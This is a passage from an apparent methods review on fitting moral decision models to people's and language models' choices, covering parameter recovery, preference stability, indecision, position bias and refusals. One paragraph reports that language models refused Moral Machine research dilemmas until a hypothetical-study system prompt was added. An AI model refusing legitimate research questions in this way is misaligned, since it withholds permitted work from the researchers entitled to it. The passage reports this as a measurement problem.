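Response times could provide more information from a short questionnaire. As mentioned earlier, respondents answered more slowly when the model gave the two options similar utilities. A choice shows only which option has the higher utility, while the response time also indicates the size of the difference, with faster answers indicating a larger one. Kim and colleagues propose adding response times to the fitting procedure in future work.

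### Finding missing terms with a neural network

Better estimates of the weights don't help if the formula lacks an important feature. Researchers often look for missing features in the cases where a model's predictions are furthest from the data. But in a large data set with many different dilemmas, the biggest gaps are often due to chance.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, give an example from about 15 million Moral Machine decisions. In one dilemma, a car was heading towards four people, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. In the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the people, while the simple model predicted 11.5%. This was the largest gap among dilemmas with at least 100 answers. But in 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of respondents chose to kill the people, so the 99.4% figure almost certainly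 comes from a fault in the data.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the predictions of a neural network trained on the same decisions. If the data equal a true pattern plus random noise, the average squared gap between model and data is

(gap between model and true pattern)² + variance of the noise

Comparing the model with the network replaces the noise with the network's errors. This helps once the network has seen enough data for its errors to be smaller than the noise. The network predicted worse than the simple model when it had little data, but it predicted better with more, which Agrawal and colleagues took as the sign that they could use the network as a guide.

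The researchers responded to the largest gaps by adding a term for choices between humans and animals, as in the preliminary study described earlier. In further rounds, they added terms for other contrasts, such as young against old, and for combinations of these with the crossing signal and the need to swerve. Accuracy on held-out decisions rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

The patterns that the new terms revealed in particular dilemmas matter more than the small rise. The researchers tested three of these dilemmas in new experiments. In the first, people choosing between a human and a dog spared criminals 11 to 28 percentage points less often than other humans. In the second, crossing illegally counted less against a group of children if no adult was with them, and three of the four predicted differences appeared. In the third, when the legality of a crossing was unclear,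 respondents gave athletes and women the benefit of the doubt but not large people and men, and all four predicted differences appeared.

This method improves a model that gives everyone the same weights. Such a model has limited accuracy because it predicts the same answer for everyone who faces the same dilemma, even when people disagree. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that always predicting the majority's answer to each exact dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, so about a fifth of the decisions went against the majority.

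### What "the group's model" can mean

To describe a group with a moral decision model, a researcher can pool the answers and fit them as if they came from one person, fit a model to each person and average the weights, or divide people into types and give each type its own weights. These methods can give very different results when people disagree.

Suppose half of a group has an altruism weight of 0 and the other half has a weight of 0.5. The group's average weight is 0.25, which no member has. The table shows how often each half would pay to give another person $1, at a precision of 10 with payoffs in dollars.

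| Cost of giving $1 | People with weight 0 | People with weight 0.5 | Whole group | Someone with weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 12% | 98% | 55% | 73% |
| $0.50 | 1% | 92% | 47% | 22% |

A person with the group's average weight would give more often than the group when giving is cheap and much less often when it is expensive. A pooled fit to both rows matches the group's rates, with a weight of 0.27 and a precision of 1.6. But everyone in the group has a precision of 10, so the low pooled precision reflects disagreement between people, not carelessness. The pooled fit also predicts badly at new prices. If giving $1 cost $1, 25% of the group would give, but the pooled fit predicts 33%.

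Averaging can still be reasonable if the aim is to reach a joint decision rather than to describe people. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues learn a model for each voter and average these models into one. Kim and colleagues see this method as a natural complement to their own because it combines individual preferences into a decision that maximises total utility. An average weight of 0.25 may be a fair compromise between the two halves of the example group, but reporting it as the group's moral view would misdescribe every member.

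Partial pooling has the same problem. A normal distribution centred on 0.25 implies that weights near 0.25 are the most common, and it pulls everyone's estimate towards a value that nobody holds.

### Fitting types with a finite mixture

In a finite mixture, each type has its own weights and precision, and the researcher doesn't have to assign people to types beforehand. For each person, the researcher calculates how probable all of that person's choices together would be under each type, multiplies each probability by that type's share of the population, and adds the products. The researcher then finds the weights, precisions and shares that make everyone's choices most probable.

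Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each type. If someone from the example group pays $0.20 to give $1, the probability that she has the weight of 0.5 rises from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12) = 89%. If she does it twice, the probability is 99%. A short questionnaire may therefore be enough to identify her type, although it couldn't measure her weight precisely without this information about the group.

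Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, used the method on 174 students in Zurich, who attended two sessions three months apart. In each session, they made 117 choices between two divisions of money. In 39 dictator games, the cost of raising or lowering another student's payoff varied. In the other 78 games, the other student first made a kind or unkind move. In one kind move, the other student gave up 550 points for the chooser and 530 for himself, and let the chooser pick between (1050, 270) and (690, 390), with the chooser's points listed first.

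The researchers fitted Charness and Rabin's function, which already had a term for bad behaviour, and added one for kind treatment. They excluded 14 students whose choices reversed repeatedly as prices rose. The pooled fit to the remaining 160 students described a modest altruist, willing to pay 33 cents to give another person $1 when ahead and about 10 cents when behind. This fit matched most of the overall rates of giving. But up to 20% of students paid to reduce the other person's payoff at some prices, which the modelled altruist would do only by mistake.

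A mixture of three types explained these choices.

| Type | Share of students | Pays to give $1 when ahead | Pays to give $1 when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | Nothing significant | Pays to take money away |

The pooled weight when ahead was about 0.26 in the first session. The two altruistic types have weights of about 0.46 and 0.13, so the pooled value describes neither.

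For the type averse to being behind, Bruhin and colleagues report a willingness to pay 78 cents to reduce the other person's payoff by $1. Under their utility function, that figure requires a weight of −3.5 on the other person's payoff, which is outside the range their experiment could measure. A weight of −0.44 gives about 30 cents, but it gives 78 cents if someone drops the minus sign in the calculation. The true figure is therefore probably nearer 30 cents.

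Researchers cannot choose the number of types by fit alone, because adding types can only improve the fit. Bruhin and colleagues used a criterion that compares this improvement with how ambiguously the model assigns people to types. Three types did best in both sessions, and almost every student had a probability close to 0 or 1 of belonging to each. The three types also stayed similar over the three months, whereas models with two or four types gave significantly different results in the two sessions. This stability is better evidence for three types than the criterion alone.

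No type was purely selfish, and simulations showed that the method would have found such a type if it existed. But Andreoni and Miller found that 23% of their students kept everything. The prices could explain much of this difference. Giving $1 usually cost at least 33 cents in their experiment, so a moderate altruist who would pay at most 15 cents to give $1 would look selfish. The types may also be specific to students. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in Germany in which about two-thirds disliked both being ahead and being behind, a combination that none of their own three types has.

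In the second session, the students also played ten trust games and two games in which they could reward or punish someone. Predictions from the three types, which used 12 preference parameters, were almost as accurate as predictions from 160 individual fits, which used 640. The one clear failure was the prediction that students averse to being behind would never return another player's trust. They did return it when the cost was moderate.

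This result does not show that types are better than partial pooling. The individual fits shared no information, as in Kim and colleagues' third benchmark, so each was noisier than necessary. A hierarchical model could have reduced that noise while still allowing for differences within each type.

### Clusters that share the meaning of values

Two people can make different choices because they rank safety and comfort differently, or because they disagree about which option is safer. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, separate these possibilities by assuming everyone agrees on what each value means. Their method learns one scoring function per value for the whole society, from comparisons such as which of two options is more comfortable. It then sorts people into clusters, each with its own weights on the values.

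The sorting alternates between assigning each person to the cluster whose model best predicts her choices and refitting each cluster's model to its members. Unlike a finite mixture, it puts each person wholly in one cluster. Occasional random changes to the clusters help it avoid settling on a poor solution.

Two measures describe the result:

- Representativeness is the average share of a person's choices that her cluster's model predicts correctly. If the model is right about 90%, 80% and 70% of three people's choices, representativeness is 0.80.
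- Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar clusters disagree (their discordance). If three clusters disagree with each other on 50%, 45% and 20% of choices, conciseness is 0.20.

Adding clusters usually raises representativeness and lowers conciseness. With one cluster per person, each model could fit that person closely, but some clusters would be nearly identical. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues balance the two measures by maximising conciseness / (1 − representativeness).

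They tested the method on 388 Swiss train travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes. The fitting problem is the same as for moral choices, though these are hardly moral. The three values were saving time, saving money and comfort. One cluster predicted 80.7% of choices, two predicted 81.5% and three predicted 84.5%. The balance between the measures was best with two clusters, but the researchers preferred three because two were barely more representative than one. The closest pair of the three clusters disagreed on about 43% of choices.

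| Main value | Travellers | Weights on time, cost and comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 |

Business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost cluster, compared with 8% overall. The method did not use the purpose of the trips, so these patterns give some independent support to the two smaller clusters.

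The large weight on comfort is harder to interpret. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if its trains ran more often and it needed fewer changes, rather than asking travellers which routes they found comfortable. When only one of these conditions was true, which happened in 28% of cases, nothing constrained how the method scored comfort. The comfort score could therefore reflect preferences that had little to do with comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect this happened in the single-cluster model, where comfort received almost all the weight. When they relaxed the procedure that keeps the meanings fixed, the same travellers' weights changed to 0.15 on time, 0.35 on cost and 0.50 on comfort.

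A neural network with no values or clusters, fitted to all the travellers as if they were one person, matched 96% of their choices. Some of the apparent differences between them may therefore come from forcing their choices into weighted sums of three scores. But the network may also have memorised many of the choices, and it is impossible to tell how many without a test on held-out choices.

A later study by the same group does include such a test, on simulated agents whose weights the researchers had set. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions. The agents are firefighters in one simulation, who weigh professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences, and cars in the other, which weigh reaching a destination against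 safety and comfort. The 2025 method correctly predicted 92% of the firefighters' held-out comparisons but only 77% of the cars'. The new version predicted 97% and 91%, partly because it collected further comparisons from the agents as it learned.

The new method also found too few groups in most of the simulations. The firefighters had five sets of weights, and the method found four clusters in eight of its ten runs and five in the other two. The cars had 14 sets, and it found four to six clusters. A method can therefore predict over 90% of choices while merging people whose weights differ, if those differences rarely change what they choose.

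## Checking a fitted model before reading its weights

In the firefighter and car simulations, the researchers set the weights themselves, so they could see which groups their method missed. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, but a researcher can still test a questionnaire on simulated respondents with known weights before anyone answers it, and then use the real answers to check what a simulation can't. These checks supplement the GARP consistency test, which doesn't test the fitted formula.

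### Parameter recovery

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a procedure in which the researcher simulates choices by agents with known weights, fits the model to those choices and compares the recovered weights with the true ones. Recovery has failed if the two correlate only weakly, or if the recovered weights are too high or too low on average. Another bad sign is a correlation between two recovered weights whose true values were uncorrelated.

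Suppose a researcher plans 100 questions for coastguard captains. In each, one option saves one extra life, but it breaks one rule in 96 of the questions and two rules in the other four. She simulates agents with a weight of 2 on lives, a weight of 1 on rules and a precision of 1. They should choose the option that saves the extra life in 73% of the one-rule questions and 50% of the two-rule questions. The table shows the recovered weights for agents who choose it in 70 of the 96 one-rule questions, the expected number.

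| Rule-breaking choices in the 4 rare questions | Share of agents | Recovered weight on lives | Recovered weight on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | No estimate | No estimate |
| 1 | 25% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 38% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 6% | No estimate | No estimate |

All of these agents have the same weights, but a quarter of them seem to care about rules twice as much as they actually do, and another quarter seem not to care about rules at all. The two recovered weights stay about 1 apart as they vary, because answers to the common questions reveal only the difference between them. All the pairs of weights in the table predict those answers equally well, so you could get a good overall fit without noticing the problem.

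This questionnaire could identify both weights with enough answers, unlike the flawed one described earlier, but four rare questions are too few. With 50 questions of each kind, the standard error of the rule weight would be about 0.4, and only about one agent in a hundred would seem to have no regard for rules.

To find out whether a questionnaire is flawed or just too short, a researcher can repeat the recovery without noise, giving the software the exact choice probabilities instead of simulated choices. The software would then recover the captains' weights perfectly, which shows that more of the rare questions would help. By contrast, *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* reports that removing the noise improved the recovery of average values, but estimates of how much the values varied between items remained poor because the model had more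 parameters than the task could support.

The simulated weights should cover the range found in real data, because recovery can work in one range and fail in another. In a learning task with 1,000 choices, Wilson and Collins recovered precision well between 1 and 10 but less well outside that range. Agents with very high precision almost always pick the better option, so their choices look alike. If participants face different questions, the simulated agents should too. In *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, each simulated agent has a real participant's parameters and answers that participant's questions 100 times.

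Successful recovery is still a best case, as Wilson and Collins stress, because the simulated agents follow the model exactly and real people don't.

### Held-out prediction, baselines and the ceiling

With real answers, a researcher can test whether the fitted weights predict better than a simple rule. "Always save more lives" is a useful baseline because it requires no fitting. Suppose it predicts 83% of a captain's held-out answers and the fitted model predicts 85%. Suppose also that, when a question is repeated, she gives her usual answer 88% of the time. No model that sees only the features of each question can expect to do better than 88%, so the fitted model has gained two of the five percentage points available above the baseline. If it did no better than the baseline, these predictions would not support its weights on anything besides the number of lives saved.

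To estimate this ceiling, researchers ask some questions more than once. If a person gives her usual answer with probability p, the best possible prediction is right with probability p, but two of her answers to the same question agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.9, the best prediction is right 90% of the time, but her answers agree only 82% of the time. Using this agreement rate as the ceiling would therefore set it too low, and a good model might appear to exceed it.

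Ho and Griffiths mention another approach, which treats a machine learning model's accuracy as an upper bound on what any theory could explain. This requires a lot of data. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network for each participant on 20 answers about whether to give a kidney to one patient, give it to another, or flip a coin. The network typically gave a probability of 96% to the answers it had seen but only 32% to new ones, slightly worse than guessing at random among the three responses.

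A model can also predict choices well and still miss the behaviour that matters. Wilson and Collins describe a simulated agent that learns from rewards. Because the agent often repeated itself, a model that merely repeats earlier choices fitted its behaviour better than one that responds to the last reward. But when the better-fitting model generated its own choices, it never learned to switch after a good option turned bad. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating choices from the fitted model and checking that the main patterns in the data reappear. For the captain, the researcher could check whether the simulated rate of rule-breaking rises as steeply with the number of lives saved as the real rate does.

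### How often people change their answers

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people repeat their own moral choices. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, answering 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. The researchers intended three of these pairs to have an obvious answer and three to be controversial.

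The larger of their two studies recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. On the obvious pairs, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time, so they departed from it in 12% to 14% of cases. In the smaller study, with 19 participants, the rate for the one pair that proved controversial was 10%. (The abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, but the paper's tables go no higher than 14%.)

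These figures overstate how consistent people are. A participant who answered by tossing a coin all 20 times a pair appeared would still have a "usual" answer, and would give it 59% of the time on average. The averages and spreads in the larger study imply that a person asked the same controversial question twice would give different answers about one time in five. Consistency also varied widely between individuals, from 50% to 100% on the controversial pairs, and only five of the 52 participants always gave the same answer to each of the six.

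Haste doesn't seem to explain the unusual answers, because participants took longer over them than over their usual ones. For one pair, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds. Participants' answers were less stable when the fitted model gave the two patients similar scores, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the difference in scores. The logit rule predicts this pattern, so a model with fixed weights and limited precision would also produce some changed answers. However, the researchers fitted the weights partly to the repeated answers, which builds in some of the correlation.

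Boerstler and colleagues tested whether the weights themselves changed by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a benchmark, they did the same with answers generated by applying the same rule every time. The figures below are for logistic regression.

| Models compared | Agreement, smaller study | Agreement, larger study |
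|---|---|---|
| Two different participants | 80% | 78% |
| Two sessions of the same participant | 85% | 83% |
| Two sessions of the fixed rule | 90% | 89% |

The last row shows how much disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers, since the rule behind those answers never changed. Participants' models disagreed more than this, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the fixed rule also makes no random errors. A participant with constant weights and ordinary logit noise would also produce less similar models. A fairer benchmark would simulate each participant with fixed weights and their own estimated precision.

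Boerstler and colleagues are also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about five points more than with others. The comparison understates the difference, because they compared different participants using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, and those models are less noisy than models fitted to a single session.

Changing preferences are a particular problem for adaptive questionnaires, which choose each question based on previous answers to learn the weights faster. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared two adaptive methods with random questions on simulated agents in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Each agent answered up to 50 questions and changed its weights once during the questioning. With five features, the better adaptive method usually recovered from the change and overtook random questioning. With ten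 features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because they still relied on answers from before the change.

The better adaptive method kept its advantage when noise affected only the final comparison of scores, but mostly lost it when the weights varied from question to question. These results come from simulations, so they show what could go wrong, but not how often it does. Still, adaptive methods select close calls, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people answer these least consistently. They recommend repeating questions on different days when the stakes are high and the choices are likely to be difficult.

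### Thresholds, refused trade-offs and one-reason rules

An additive model assumes that each unit of a feature adds the same amount to the score. Suppose a participant favours patients under 50 but doesn't care about their exact age. She answers the same number of questions about each of three pairs of patients, where the two patients in a pair are ten years apart in age, and the researcher fits a single weight per year of age.

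| Ages of the two patients | How often she chooses the younger | Prediction of the fitted additive model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 40 | 50% | 63% |
| 45 and 55 | 88% | 63% |
| 60 and 70 | 50% | 63% |

The average prediction is exactly right, but the model is wrong about every pair. Its errors go in opposite directions for recognisable kinds of question. Collecting more answers wouldn't remove these errors, but adding a feature for being under 50 would.

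Features can also affect each other's importance. For example, a participant might give more weight to a patient's children if the patient is young. Keswani and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that an act's moral status is not always the sum of separate contributions. In their simulations, additive models became less accurate as the agents used more of these interactions, and adaptive questioning lost its advantage.

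A one-reason rule is harder to detect. Under the fixed rule in Boerstler and colleagues' smaller study, the patient with more dependants got the kidney, and other features served only to break ties. Suppose a participant ranks patients by dependants, then by fewer past crimes, then by decades of life gained, and that each feature ranges from 0 to 2. An additive model with weights of 9, 3 and 1 reproduces all of her choices, because the largest advantage on the last two features is 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8, less than the 9 points for one extra dependant.

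The weights suggest that, for her, a difference of more than three past crimes would outweigh one dependant, but no number of crimes would. A choice between a patient with four past crimes and one more dependant, and a patient with no crimes and the same life expectancy, would expose the error. The model would favour the patient with no crimes by 12 to 9, while she would choose the patient with more dependants. The same test can reveal someone who refuses to break a rule for any number of lives. In the fitted model, such a refusal often appears as a weight at the limit of the range that the software allows, which Wilson and Collins list as a common warning sign.

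Before concluding that one formula describes people better than another, a researcher should also check that the questions can distinguish between them. Wilson and Collins do this by simulating data from every candidate model and fitting every candidate to each data set. In their example with noisy choices, the most complex of five models came out best on only 30% of the data sets simulated from it. A simple additive formula could likewise come out best even when a different formula produced the choices.

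### "Cannot decide" answers

Most questionnaires force a choice, which hides the difference between a firm preference and a reluctant guess. McElfresh and colleagues asked people 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could flip a coin instead. The group with the coin option used it in 30% of its answers.

Such answers aren't ties, though researchers often treat them that way. If they were, splitting them evenly between the patients would reproduce the forced group's results, but it doesn't.

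| Group and treatment of coin flips | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83% |
| Coin flips allowed, then split evenly | 77% |
| Coin flips allowed, then discarded | 89% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who flipped a coin would have chosen the more popular patient if forced to choose. They leaned towards one patient but preferred not to act on that leaning. McElfresh and colleagues report that when the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, participants overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most flipped a coin if they could. A weight on alcohol fitted to forced choices would therefore partly reflect differences that most people would rather ignore.

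A second survey compared five models of indecision, using answers from the 106 participants who flipped a coin at least once in 40 questions. The middle column shows how often each model best predicted a participant's held-out answers.

| When the model expects a coin flip | Best model for | Typical probability of a held-out answer |
|---|---|---|
| The patients score about the same | 27% | 43% |
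| Both patients score highly | 21% | 44% |
| The patients score very differently | 10% | 41% |
| Both patients score poorly | 8% | 41% |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0% | 39% |
| Standard logit model | 5% | 41% |
| Neural network | 28% | 32% |

No single account of indecision suits everyone, and the best improve on the standard logit model by only two or three points. McElfresh and colleagues also report that two of the indecision models beat the logit model in a separate group that had to choose. That result is weaker than it looks, because the two models did equally well even though one attributes indecision to the patients having similar scores and the other to their having different scores. Both models count the difference between the patients twice. Since the researchers limited the size of the weights, this let the models represent more decisive people than the logit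 model could, which probably explains their advantage.

Language models rarely choose a coin-flip option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that they expressed indecision far less often than people did, even when the option was reworded to say that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, or that the two were too similar.

### Telling errors from values

A model can pass all of these checks and still represent a person's errors as her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never rule this out. They divide an agent into a goal and a planner, the process that turns the goal into actions, including the agent's biases. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. For example, if a captain always saves as many people as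 she can, each row below fits everything she does.

| Her goal | Her planner |
|---|---|
| Save lives | Picks the action that serves her goal best |
| Lose lives | Picks the action that serves her goal worst |
| None | Produces these actions whatever her goal is |
| Perform exactly these actions | Picks the action that serves her goal best |

Better questions can't help, because the proof assumes that the researcher already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which pair of goal and planner is right either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the captain's behaviour determines that behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. The last two rows are close to this minimum because they contain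 little beyond that description. The second row is the first with two signs reversed, so the two are about equally simple.

A realistic account of a human being is probably longer than any of these empty explanations, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the empty explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty explanations are simple in any programming language that can express them briefly, but they give only informal arguments that realistic accounts are longer.

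In practice, analysts rule out the absurd explanations by assumption. The logit rule, for example, requires precision to be zero or greater. If precision could be negative, a captain with weights of −1 on lives and −1 on rules and a precision of −1 would make the same choices as one with weights of 1 and 1 and a precision of 1. The logit rule also treats errors as random, so any systematic bias appears as part of the agent's values unless the model has a separate term for it.

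Some of these terms are uncontroversial. If a participant tends to pick the patient on the left, almost everyone would call that a bias, though doing so is still a value judgment. Such a participant will seem to favour whichever kind of patient usually appears on the left. Researchers can shuffle the positions, as Boerstler and colleagues did, and estimate the bias separately. In Wilson and Collins's simulations, adding a term for side bias greatly improved recovery of the other parameters.

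People disagree about some such cases, including whether the CNI model's preference for inaction is a moral principle. Similarly, a participant who changes their answer to a kidney question could have made a mistake, changed their mind or considered the patients equally deserving. Researchers can use more complex models to estimate particular biases alongside the weights, as Abels and colleagues did for language models, but they still have to decide what counts as a bias.

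Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions of this kind will be enough. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions. A researcher can also fit the model under several plausible accounts of how people decide and report which weights change, as van Leeuwen and Alger did for risk aversion.

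## Fitting a moral decision model to an AI model

Researchers can fit a decision model to a language model with the same formulas that they use for people. A language model is in some ways easier to study, because it can answer thousands of questions, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't affect it. But its answers can depend on details such as the order of the options, and it has nothing to gain or lose. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026), a language model played games for hypothetical money, and raising the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 did not affect the results.

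### Defining the agent

A fitted weight describes a language model together with its prompt and settings, including the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and how much it reasons before answering. Even two versions of the same product can behave very differently. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking 75% of a growing pot. In a variant where the players split the pot equally if neither takes it, GPT-5.1 passed at every turn. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the pot from the third turn onwards.

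A researcher therefore needs to record the exact version, prompt and settings, and to fit a separate decision model to each combination.

The form of the question matters too. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks language models whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and whether the model would. These questions measure a moral judgment, a prediction about people and a stated intention, so the answers to each should be fitted separately. Saponara and colleagues gave language models the social value orientation slider and asked them either to choose as a participant or to predict a participant's choice. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when it chose and as prosocial when it predicted.

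### Repeating questions

A researcher can estimate how likely a language model is to choose an option by asking the same question 100 times in new conversations and counting the answers. Some providers also report the probability of each possible next word, and Saponara and colleagues read the choice probabilities directly from these. This avoids sampling error, but the model must answer without reasoning first, so the results may not hold when it does reason.

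Repeating questions shows how noisy the answers are, which helps in estimating precision and the lapse rate, but it can't replace asking new ones. Suppose a researcher puts 12 dilemmas to a language model ten times each, and it never changes its answer to any of them. The 120 answers contain no more information about its weights than the first 12, so treating all 120 as independent would make the standard errors about three times too small.

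### Order and labels

Suppose a language model can give up $2 so that a stranger receives $6. It gives 80% of the time when the prompt lists giving first and 40% of the time when the prompt lists it second. The logit rule uses the logarithm of the odds of giving, which is 1.39 at 80% and −0.41 at 40%. The midpoint of these two values, 0.49, measures the preference for giving. The distance from the midpoint to either value, 0.90, measures the bias towards whichever option comes first.

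With payoffs in dollars and a precision of 1, using only one order would badly distort the altruism weight:

| Answers used | Estimated altruism weight |
|---|---|
| Giving listed first | 0.42 |
| Giving listed second | 0.20 |
| Both orders, with a term for position bias | 0.31 |

A moral decision model fitted to a language model's choices needs a term for position bias, even if the researcher asks each question with the options in both orders and averages the results. Without that term, a language model that always picked the first option would choose each option half the time and look indifferent between them. Language models can also favor a label such as A or B, so the researcher should swap the labels independently of the order. With two options, that makes four versions of each question.

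The correction has to be specific to each language model. When Saponara and colleagues reversed the nine options in each slider question, the average score fell, but GPT-5.4's score rose.

### Wording

Suppose a researcher writes five versions of a questionnaire and fits an altruism weight to each, with so many questions that the error within each version is negligible. The weights are 0.45, 0.30, 0.38, 0.22 and 0.40. Their average is 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.09 and a standard error of 0.04. The researcher can reduce this standard error by adding versions, but not by collecting more answers to the same five. A hierarchical model can treat the versions like people in a group, estimating both the average weight and the spread between wordings. If two language models differ by less than this spread, a comparison based on a single wording could easily rank them in the wrong order.

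Some rewordings also change the information in the question. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares language models' decisions on 100 dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. The two sets of decisions agreed in 73% to 97% of cases, depending on the language model. To interpret these figures, the researcher needs to know how often the decisions would agree if the same prompt were repeated.

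### Refusals and misunderstandings

When Lu and colleagues first gave language models the Moral Machine dilemmas, the models often refused to answer. The researchers then added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) explaining that the scenarios were hypothetical and part of a research study. The models then answered, but they may choose differently without that prompt. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) uses a follow-up question to clarify the task, and records a refusal only if the model still won't choose.

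The remaining refusals can bias the results. Suppose a language model answers 70 of 100 dilemmas and breaks the rule in 49 of them. If the researcher discards the refusals, its rate of rule-breaking is 70%, but the true rate across all 100 dilemmas could be anywhere from 49% to 79%, depending on what it would have done in the other 30. Discarding refusals is safe only if they are unrelated to the content of the dilemmas. Otherwise, the researcher can report the range or include refusal in the decision model as a third response, like the coin flip in the kidney experiments. Formatting errors raise the same problem, but they are often rare. Lu and colleagues excluded 3.2% of answers from their games for this reason, too few to change the overall pattern.

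A language model can also give a well-formed answer without understanding the task. Saponara and colleagues gave language models the comprehension test from an earlier experiment with people. Most passed more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed less than 23% of the time. Weights fitted to the choices of these three would be hard to interpret as preferences over payoffs.

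### Fitting preferences and errors together

In October 2026, Abels and colleagues published the study of shared-resource games mentioned earlier. Their utility function includes money, equality and the environment:

utility = [m × ((1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff) − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome] / 10

Here w is the altruism weight, and m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment. A negative q means the agent prefers a larger gap. The absolute values of m, q and e sum to one. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player receives per round, only sets the scale.

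Suppose an agent with w = 0.2, m = 0.5, q = 0.2 and e = 0.3 has two possible actions.

| Action | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Environmental outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Contribute | 15 | 17 | 4 | 0.85 |

At a precision of 20, the agent contributes 95% of the time. Precision is one of five parameters that describe how the agent turns its preferences into choices. The others are:

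- a discount factor, which reduces the importance of later rounds
- the probability of planning for the current round only
- a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action
- the lapse rate

The decision model predicts a choice by calculating the probability of each action with full planning and with planning for one round, then combining them. Suppose an agent would contribute four tokens with probability 0.6 if it planned fully and 0.1 if it considered only the current round. It lapses 5% of the time, choosing at random among 11 actions. When it doesn't lapse, it plans for one round 20% of the time and plans fully otherwise. The probability that it contributes four tokens is 0.95 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) + 0.05/11 ≈ 0.48.

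Abels and colleagues fitted this decision model to choices in three games. In each game, a language model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner, and both choose a number from 0 to 10 each round.

- In the public goods game, each token that a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but also gives tokens to the partner.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risk losing part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
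- In the common-pool resource game, players draw on a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much.

The choices also affect an environmental outcome that earns neither player any money. In some public goods games, contributing helps the partner but harms the environment, which separates concern for the partner from concern for the environment. The prompt states the rule that the partner follows, so unlike van Leeuwen and Alger, who studied people, the researchers didn't need to estimate what the language model expected its partner to do.

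The language models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios for each game, running 100 of them ten times and the rest once. They repeated this for each of 24 personas, which are instructions describing what the language model should care about, and also without a persona, for a total of about 315,000 games. The language models also took 15 preference tests containing 220 questions. Some were established tests such as the social value orientation slider, and others offered choices between money and environmental causes.

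### When tests and games give different weights

Without a persona, all three language models had altruism weights near 0.5 in the preference tests and near zero in the games. The weight on the environment was also high in the tests and much lower in the games. The weight on equality was close to zero in both.
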